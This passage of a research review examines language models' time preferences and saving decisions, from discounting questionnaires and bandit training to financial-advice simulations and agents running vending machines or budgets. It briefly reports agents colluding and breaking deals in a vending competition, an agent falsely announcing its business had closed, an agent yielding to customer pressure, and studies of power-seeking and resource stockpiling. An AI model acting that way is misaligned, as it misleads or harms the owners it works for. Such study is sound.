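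chance of waiting = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))).

The chance of waiting is one-half when r = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. If a longer delay makes a model less likely to wait and a larger extra payment makes it more likely to, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the extra payment needed to keep the chance at one-half rises with the delay.

Most of the models did not follow this pattern, including several that reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B required a smaller extra payment for longer delays, like a person who wants 20% more to wait a week but only 10% more to wait six months. Qwen3-8B discounted in the expected direction with and without reasoning, though only weakly over short delays, and reasoning changed the size of the extra payment it required.

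These results do not show whether reasoning reduces present bias. Some of the questions could help answer this, because they offer the same two-week wait starting today, in two weeks or in four weeks. But the formula includes only the length of the wait, so it treats all three offers alike. Anyone with the original answers could compare the responses to each offer.

Reasoning had mixed effects on other biases. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B weighed gains and losses about equally, whereas people usually give losses more weight. But it strongly preferred gambles with known odds to those with unknown odds, as people do. It would also sell household items for an average of $5.17 but pay $7.89 for the same items, whereas people usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Tak and colleagues think models may need training signals that specifically represent time and opportunity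 cost.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) examines reasoning in finer steps by giving models progressively larger reasoning budgets. None of the six biases it covers concerns time, although the benchmark that supplied its questions also has a test for hyperbolic discounting.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining). Developers then often train it on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning). In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models to test which stage biases come from.

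They used OLMo-7B, which its developers had tuned on the Tulu-2 dataset, and T5-11B, which its developers had tuned on the Flan dataset. They tuned each pretrained model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which produced 12 models. They then measured 32 biases. For each, they compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias, and converted the difference into a score between −1 and 1.

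Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 if they shared pretraining and 1.33 if they didn't. It was 1.24 if they shared instruction data and 1.28 if they didn't. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned. The overlap between the groups was still large, so pretraining explains only part of the variation.

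Hyperbolic discounting was one of the 32 biases, but the models showed little of it.

| Pretrained model and tuning data | Average score for hyperbolic discounting | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| T5, Flan | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.26 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.10 |

The random seed mattered more than the pretrained model or the instruction data, so the general finding about pretraining may not hold for discounting. These models were also fairly weak, and models that understand the questions better might show a clearer bias.

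Instruction tuning could still change some biases considerably. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. On valid arguments, the original T5 model's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. The study did not test reinforcement learning.

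### Reinforcement learning on bandit problems

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested reinforcement learning using three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most of their tasks were bandit problems, named after slot machines. The model presses one button at a time for 50 steps, choosing from a set in which each button has a different average reward. The model isn't told these averages. To earn the highest total, it must try enough buttons to find a good one and then press that one often.

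The models were greedy, meaning they settled too early on the best button they had tried. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the larger two tried 65%. They tried few new buttons after the first ten steps. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

The smallest model also had a frequency bias. It tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if the reward was low. When one action had appeared many times, the model chose it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues think the bias comes from pretraining, which teaches models to continue patterns in text.

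The largest model also often failed to act on its own correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus for having been tried only a few times. The model identified the button with the highest score in 87% of cases. But even when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and roughly 60% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

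The researchers then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning for 30,000 updates. The models wrote out their reasoning and chose a button, and training favoured the reasoning and choices that earned more. To stop the models from memorising answers, the researchers drew 16 problems from a pool of 512 for each round.

| Failing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Greediness: share of ten buttons tried by the 2-billion-parameter model | 40% | About half |
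| Frequency bias: share of choices that repeat the most frequent action, after up to ten repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Knowing without doing: share of correct calculations followed by the best action, in the 27-billion-parameter model | 21% | No figure reported |

After training, both models lost less reward relative to the best possible choices, but both failings remained. When the history contained many repetitions of one action, the trained model still repeated it often, whereas a model choosing at random among ten buttons would pick it 10% of the time. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap in the largest model, which they did not train.

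The amount of training also mattered. After 10,000 updates, the smallest model tried fewer buttons than before training, and the number rose only later, so a developer who stopped early could have made the model greedier. A one-point bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons the model tried from about 50% to 70%, so changing the reward helped more than the original training had.

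Imitation worked better than learning from rewards. When the researchers trained the smallest model to copy 32,000 runs of the standard algorithm, it performed about as well as the algorithm. Learning from examples therefore doesn't have to make an agent short-sighted if the examples are good.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from similar tasks. It trained language models on bandit problems by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Both methods improved performance, and the gains carried over to problems six times as long and to new kinds of reward. But the trained models explored too little and relied on what they already knew. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which useful exploration is rare and choosing a familiar good option is common. It was also hard to credit an early test for a much later reward, which made the problem worse. Because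 an agent can earn more after training and still be short-sighted, a higher average score is not enough to show that training has removed undersaving.

### Why greediness is not present bias

A greedy agent looks like a present-biased one because both give up a later gain for a reward now. A small bandit problem shows that the causes differ. An agent has ten steps and presses one of two buttons at each step. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other is untested and equally likely to give 0.8 every time or nothing every time, so its expected reward is 0.4 per press.

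Pressing the familiar button ten times earns 5. Testing the other button once earns 0.4 on average. The agent can then use the better button for the remaining nine steps, earning an average of 0.65 per step and 6.25 in total. A greedy agent never tests the other button, because it compares only the immediate rewards of 0.4 and 0.5 and ignores the value of what it would learn.

A present-biased agent accounts for that value but may keep postponing the test. Testing now instead of at the next step loses 0.1 immediately and gains 0.25 later. With β = 0.5, the later gain counts as 0.125, so the agent tests now, but with β = 0.3 it counts as 0.075, so the agent puts the test off. At the next step it faces the same comparison and, if it doesn't foresee its own bias, puts the test off again. It always plans to run the test soon, whereas the greedy agent never plans to run it.

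The two failings need different remedies. The present-biased agent would welcome a rule forcing it to test the button at the next step, because it already wants its later self to do so. The greedy agent would have no reason to accept the rule, but it would change its behaviour if told the untested button's reward. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button at the start, the largest one performed nearly as well as the standard algorithm. Its main problem was therefore that it had gathered too little information, which is closer to inattention than to present bias. Reinforcement learning may reduce one failing without affecting the other.

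### The experiment that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured a language model's time preferences before and after reinforcement learning, though several studies have done part of such an experiment.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, shifted the activations of Qwen3-32B along a direction that separates short-term from long-term choices. This raised or lowered the amount at which the model would wait for a later payment, depending on the direction of steering. Moderate steering also improved one measure of performance on a travel-planning benchmark. The experiment changes a single model in a known way, but without training, so it can't show what reinforcement learning would do.

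Risk aversion is another economic preference that training can change. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all 12 models they tested were risk-averse, and that further training could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. The models' preferences also changed with the wording of the prompt. Researchers studying time preferences would therefore need to use several wordings at every stage of training, or they might mistake an effect of wording for an effect of training.

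*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests whether a model's tendency to seek power or resources changes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on a checkable result. The study gives the same 76 tasks to OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training, 14 of them during or after RLVR. Because the prompts and scoring stay the same, a change in the answers would be easier to attribute to training. Researchers could test patience directly by using the same design with choices about time. But Tak and colleagues found no orderly discounting in the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, so it would be better to start with a model whose choices about time are orderly.

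Researchers could also train copies of the same model, some on human approval and others on outcomes. Before and after training, each copy would divide 120 units over three periods and restate its plan in each period. Suppose that before training, a copy planned to consume 60, 30 and 30 units but consumed 60, 40 and 20. If it both planned and consumed 40, 40 and 40 after training, training would have removed behaviour that looks like present bias. If it instead planned and consumed 60, 37 and 23, it would have become consistent but remained impatient.

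## Language models making saving decisions over many periods

A language model's choice between two payments on a questionnaire has no consequences, but in real saving each decision changes how much is left for the next. A slight tendency to spend or hold back can therefore lead to a serious shortage or a lot of unused money. Researchers have now given language models decisions of this kind in very different roles: advising people about their money, predicting what a household would do, and managing a budget to finish a task or run a business. A model that manages a budget can fall short of its own objective by saving too little. A model that gives advice or imitates a household can make similar mistakes, but the consequences fall on somebody else, and the mistakes may reflect what the model expects of people.

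### Advice followed for a lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) worked out what would happen to people who followed all of a language model's financial advice. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts each: a description of their finances, a request for spending advice for the coming year, and a request for investment advice. After removing vague and apparently AI-written answers, they had prompts from 952 people.

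They then simulated 1,000 lives. Each person starts work at 22 with no wealth, retires at 65 and dies by 90. Wages, unemployment and investment returns vary randomly, in line with US data. In each simulated year, the program picks a prompt written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, then turns the answer into dollar amounts, which the simulated person follows exactly.

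In one case, a 26-year-old with $62,223 in after-tax income and $24,380 in savings asks for ways to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund worth three to six months of essential expenses, automatic investing of 15–25% of gross income, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini translates this advice into consuming $44,378 and saving $17,845, or 29% of after-tax income.

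Under this advice, almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in financial wealth by age 30, and they had over $1 million by retirement. More than a fifth of the respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. GPT-5.2 mentioned the need for ready cash in 84% of its answers, compared with only 6% of respondents. It also adjusted its advice sensibly to circumstances. It recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income when a prompt mentioned economic conditions such as inflation or a possible recession, as precautionary saving requires, and about 10 points less when a prompt mentioned financial hardship.

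To measure the patience implied by the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the preferences that would lead a rational person in the same simulated economy to build up similar wealth and hold a similar share of it in stocks. The table gives the best-fitting yearly discount factor, δ. The last column shows how much a payoff 40 years away is worth at that δ, relative to the same payoff now.

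| Prompts | Model | δ | Weight on a payoff in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 3.8 |
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 3.5 |
| Written by respondents | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 8.2 |
| Structured, written by the researchers | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 0.67 |

Economists usually assume that δ is below 1. A value above 1 means that a payoff counts for more the later it comes. With δ = 1.034, the agent in the 120-unit example would consume 38.7, 40.0 and 41.3 units in successive periods. The effect is small over a few periods but becomes very large over a working life.

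### A buffer that goes unused

GPT-5.2 was better at telling people to save than at telling them when to spend their savings. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 told them to cut their consumption by about as much, even when they had plenty of savings to draw on. A rational person in the same economy hardly cuts consumption, because the savings are meant to cover a loss of income.

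Saving a reserve and never spending it can be worse than saving nothing. The earner in the precautionary example earns 100 now and will earn either 50 or 150 next period. Compared with saving nothing, saving 11.2 now raises expected utility by 0.018 if the earner spends it next period, but lowers it by 0.119 if the earner never spends it.

The advice for retirement had the same weakness. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of the person's assets or less, while the rational person almost never withdrew so little. Human financial advisers often recommend a 4% rule, but a fixed percentage ignores how many years the person has left. Even with no investment returns, someone who withdraws 4% of the remaining balance each year still has 36% of the original sum after 25 years, by which time everyone in the simulation has died. Spending the money evenly over 25 years would mean withdrawing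 4% of the balance in the first year, 10% when ten years remain, and everything in the last year.

GPT-5.2 also relied on round numbers. In its recommendations for working life, 31% of the saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the amounts were multiples of $5,000.

The result is oversaving combined with inattention. People who followed the advice would give up consumption they could easily afford, and the advice did not respond properly to facts that should determine spending, such as a lost job or the number of years left. Present bias would have reduced wealth instead.

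Many respondents didn't say how much they had saved, so GPT-5.2 might have lacked information it needed. Choukhmane and colleagues tested this by adding all the relevant facts to each prompt and asking directly for dollar amounts. Consumption still fell almost as much after a job loss. The share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only slightly, to 92%, and the share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell to 19%.

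The structured prompt made more difference. It added assumptions about investment returns, taxes and Social Security to the same facts, and instructed GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Consumption then fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and retirees spent more of their savings. So GPT-5.2 could give better advice, but didn't until the prompt specified the kind of problem. Similarly, the bank customers studied by Karlan and colleagues saved more after a reminder.

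Choukhmane and colleagues consider two other explanations for the high δ. GPT-5.2 might assume that people want to leave money to their heirs, although respondents rarely mentioned this. Or it might be paternalistic, setting high targets because people tend to miss them. For example, an adviser who wants a client to save 15% of their income but expects them to reach only three-quarters of any target should recommend 20%. Both explanations could justify saving a lot during working life, but neither easily explains why GPT-5.2 would advise someone with a large emergency fund to halve their spending in an emergency. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5.2 repeats the standard advice in its training text, which is more about building up savings than using them.

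The estimate of δ fell below 1 when only the prompt changed, so it does not measure a fixed level of patience in GPT-5.2. The advice also varied with who was asking. Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who had, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they save less. When the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, the median standard deviation of recommended yearly consumption was about $3,200.

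The simulation can't test for present bias, because GPT-5.2 had no memory of its previous year's recommendation and never made a long-term plan that it could later abandon. The results also assume that people follow the advice exactly, which real people may not do.

### A model trained to answer like a household

A model that imitates households might be expected to copy their undersaving. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, tested such a model, YN-master-9B. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, on 200,000 examples from household surveys. Each example describes a household and asks a multiple-choice question, and the training favours the answer recorded in the survey. The model therefore learned to predict what people report about their finances and themselves, and was not rewarded for good saving. On households it had not seen, it predicted 74%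 of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for always giving the most common answer to each question.

The researchers then used the model to make spending decisions for 1,060 real urban households in China from September to December 2018, when a tax cut took effect. Each month, the model chose what share of a household's available money to consume, from 33 options between nothing and everything. The rest carried over to the next month. Li and colleagues compared its choices with those of a rational planner with the same options and budget.

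In September, when both started with the same amounts, the model chose to consume a smaller share of the available money than the planner did for 65.8% of households (survey-weighted). On average, the model chose 25.8% and the planner 38.4%. Over the four months, the model consumed 30,141 yuan per household and the planner 43,235.

To compare these choices with what households spent in 2018, the researchers added each household's earlier spending for the other eight months. Actual consumption averaged 99,301 yuan for the year.

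| Decision-maker | Predicted yearly consumption (yuan) | Difference from actual |
|---|---|---|
| Rational planner | 92,840 | −6.5% |
| YN-master-9B | 79,746 | −19.7% |
| YN-Lite-4B, a smaller model | 90,544 | −8.8% |
| YN-mini, the smallest model | 116,041 | +16.9% |
| YN-master-9B with the planner's advice | 93,084 | −6.3% |

Ordinary patience can't explain why YN-master-9B saved so much. The researchers had set the planner's discount factor to fit the households' past spending, and the best fit was the highest value they allowed, 0.999999 a month. This made the planner almost perfectly patient, yet the model saved much more than the planner did. The model wasn't copying real households either, since they spent more than both the model and the planner.

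The most likely explanation is that predicting survey answers did not teach the model to manage a monthly budget. Its response to the tax cut supports this. The cut gave each household about 221 yuan more over the period. The planner raised consumption by 250 yuan, while YN-master-9B lowered it by 904 yuan. When the researchers showed the model the planner's recommendation each month, the model followed it closely and most of the gap disappeared.

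YN-mini learned from the same kind of survey data and made households spend too much, so training on human answers doesn't always push saving in the same direction. A model's error on the average also may not show how well it predicts individual cases. YN-master-9B underestimated total spending, but its predictions for individual households were off by 51,312 yuan on average, slightly less than the planner's 53,128.

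### Cautious or reckless when resources run low

Unlike an adviser, an agent that manages its own budget risks having to stop when the budget runs out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* shows that an agent with little left becomes cautious if its horizon is long and reckless if the horizon is short.

One of the paper's examples is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin is equally likely to win $10 or lose $10, so it pays nothing on average. A player who runs out of money has to stop. With $1 and one round left, a player who flips the golden coin can lose only $1, so they end with either $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. Flipping the silver coin leaves them with a certain $2.

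The golden coin is less appealing when the game is longer or the player has more money. The table shows the average final amount for each starting coin if the player plays as well as possible afterwards.

| Money and rounds left | Golden coin first | Silver coin first |
|---|---|---|
| $1, one round | $5.50 | $2.00 |
| $1, three rounds | $6.88 | $6.50 |
| $1, ten rounds | About $10 | At least $11 |
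| $20, one round | $20 | $21 |

With ten rounds left, losing the first flip costs the player nine further rounds of income, so the player keeps the dollar safe. With $20, the player would bear the full $10 loss, so the player has no reason to gamble. The paper also proves that agents with large enough reserves choose the option with the highest average payoff, and that the reserve they need shrinks as the end approaches.

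The researchers also gave the game to five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, telling each to maximise its expected returns from a starting budget of $1. With ten rounds, all five chose the silver coin. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose the golden coin when they could reason for as long as they needed. When told to reason as little as possible, they chose the silver coin, as did the two models without built-in reasoning. The researchers present this only as an illustration because they tested just a few models, all of which are now old. The results suggest that models which reason more may take more risks when their budget is nearly gone, and that a model which reasons less may be cautious because it has failed to work out the odds.

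Whether such a gamble is a mistake depends on who pays for the loss. The player in the last round is right to flip the golden coin if the debt disappears when the game stops. If the owner of the budget must cover the whole $10, the golden coin leaves the owner with $1 on average and the silver coin leaves $2. A trading agent could put its owner in this position, because bankruptcy ends the agent's task but not the owner's debts.

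A larger penalty for big losses would not help, because the agent never bears the part that exceeds its budget. The paper recommends rewarding a safe option that can't lead to the bad outcome. It also shows that a longer horizon makes safe choices more attractive. An agent trained on short episodes could therefore become reckless near the end of each one if its budget were low.

### Agents that run a business

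Businesses have to save cash for bills, stock for future customers and time to order more before they run out. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test, had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet run a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, the agent couldn't get items into the machine, wrongly concluded that the business had failed, and sent emails announcing its closure. It stopped operating the machine and later complained about fees charged after the supposed closure.

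Agents have also lost real money. Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. Futurism describes a similar trial at a newspaper's office, where an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. These agents spent too much, but impatience doesn't seem to be the reason. In Anthropic's shop, at least, the agent gave in to pressure from customers.

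Newer agents do better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the simulation, made by the testing company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a machine for a year and is scored on its final balance. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. When agents competed with each other, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition lowers profits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. We also can't tell from a final balance whether an agent kept too little stock or too much.

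*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded more of what happened during the simulation. Its agents ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. New stock took about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and moving it to a machine required a visit that cost 35 yuan. The agents paid rent for stock in the warehouse, and the stock eventually expired. Their goal was to finish with the highest total of cash and usable stock.

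The researchers compared five language models with a simple program that used a standard rule for holding stock. The rule weighs the cost of running out against the cost of having too much:

share of occasions on which stock should suffice = cost of one missed sale / (cost of one missed sale + cost of one leftover unit).

If a missed sale costs 4 yuan in profit and a leftover unit costs 1 yuan in storage and waste, the business should hold enough stock to meet demand 80% of the time. This is a form of precautionary saving, because the right reserve depends on how uncertain demand is.

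| Agent | Final cash and stock (thousand yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% |
| Simple program | 211 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% |

Each language model's result is an average over three runs. In all 15 runs, the agent finished with more than it started with. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple program, and it did so in every run.

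The weaker agents often left resources unused. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a machine was completely empty on a quarter of the days, on average. Both Claude and Kimi K3 left machines empty while the warehouse held suitable products, which loses sales now without adding any later.

In one run, Kimi K3 had shortages of some products while hoarding others. Between days 136 and 169, it placed the same order for 21 products six times, though some were running low and others had not sold at all in that time. It ordered another 80 units of one unsold product when the warehouse already held 2,158, which cost about 65 yuan a day in rent. In another run, Kimi K3 tried to send 49 batches of stock to machines, and the simulation rejected all of them because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total but hadn't checked which products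 they were.

In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the opposite mistake and used resources too readily. It paid to visit a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the day before, and added four items.

These cases look like inattention. The agents could have looked up the facts they needed, and using those facts better would have improved their scores. Shi and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each mistake is. The agents also didn't clearly learn from experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though changing conditions may explain some of this.

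The study did not test for present bias, but its design would allow it. Each agent had a notebook where it could record plans and reread them on later days. If an agent wrote that it would keep 20,000 yuan in reserve and then spent the money even though nothing unexpected had happened, it would be abandoning its own plan, as a present-biased person does.

Running out of cash was much more common in a simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Language models acted as a company's chief financial officer for 132 months, and a run ended with a score of zero if the company's cash fell below zero. Each month, the agent could update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Requests for money could fail, and the money from successful ones took one to six months to arrive. Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full period. Larger models did not reliably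 do better, and one with 9 billion parameters clearly beat one with 397 billion.

An agent in this position must request money long before it needs it. If the company loses $1 million a month, it needs $6 million in cash when it makes a successful request, because the money may take six months to arrive. To allow for three failed requests first, it needs $9 million. An agent that waits until cash looks low will ask too late, even if it cares about the last month as much as the first. The high failure rate shows that the agents didn't keep enough cash available, but some runs may have failed through bad luck or because the agents misread the accounts.

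### Agents with limited tokens and searches

Language-model agents also use resources when they think and look things up. Developers often measure this use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some agents barely adjust their use to the amount available. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), *Gemini 2.5 Pro* made an average of 13.8 searches per question when it was allowed 30, and 14.2 when it was allowed 100. Its accuracy hardly changed either. It followed the same routine each time and stopped when it found a plausible answer.

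The agent ignored remaining searches that might have helped it find better answers. This was not saving, because it could not use those searches later. Agents that took account of their search budget performed better, mainly because they adapted their strategy to it.

Other agents run out of budget before they finish. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a limited budget for turning their own abilities into cheaper tools that could do the same work. In 21 of 60 runs, they used up the budget before declaring the task finished. Some produced much better results when allowed to continue past the limit, so running out had hurt their performance. But most agents' tools still performed worse than the underlying model for reasons unrelated to the budget. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often declared the task complete early in the run, with budget left over.

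Poor forecasting could explain why agents run short. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether five models could predict how much of their budget they would still need. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching for information, software repairs, and managing a warehouse. The researchers recorded complete attempts without a budget limit, then showed each model its own attempt up to a certain point. They asked it to estimate a range for how much the rest would use, or to say that the task could no longer succeed.

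In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it. In attempts that eventually failed, they usually still predicted that success was possible after 60% of the budget was gone, and they began to warn of failure only in the last 20%. Models that completed more tasks tended to be better at judging whether an attempt would succeed, but the correlation was only about 0.35.

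An agent that acted on such forecasts would undersave. Suppose it has 90,000 tokens left and expects to need 60,000, but will need all 90,000. It might spend the apparent surplus of 30,000 on extra checks now and run out before the end. Like the inattentive agent in the 120-unit example, it would be happy to save more if it knew its future needs. Lin and colleagues measured forecasts rather than spending, so they didn't show that agents undersave, but the forecast errors are in the direction that would cause undersaving.

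This optimism also weakens the argument that limited computation will lead AI agents to stockpile resources, because that argument holds only for agents that allow for their own forecasting errors.

The forecasts are still useful. If an agent had stopped whenever it predicted failure, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts. It would occasionally have given up on an attempt that was going to succeed, but this would have lowered the share of tasks completed by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The agent could use the saved tokens on another task if its budget allowed it to carry them over.

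Training improved the forecasts but did not make them reliable. Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of correct predictions, and its accuracy at judging whether a task could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting how much budget the task would need was harder, and even after further reinforcement learning, the true amount fell within the model's predicted range at most 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, so rewards alone were not enough to teach this model how much to keep for later.
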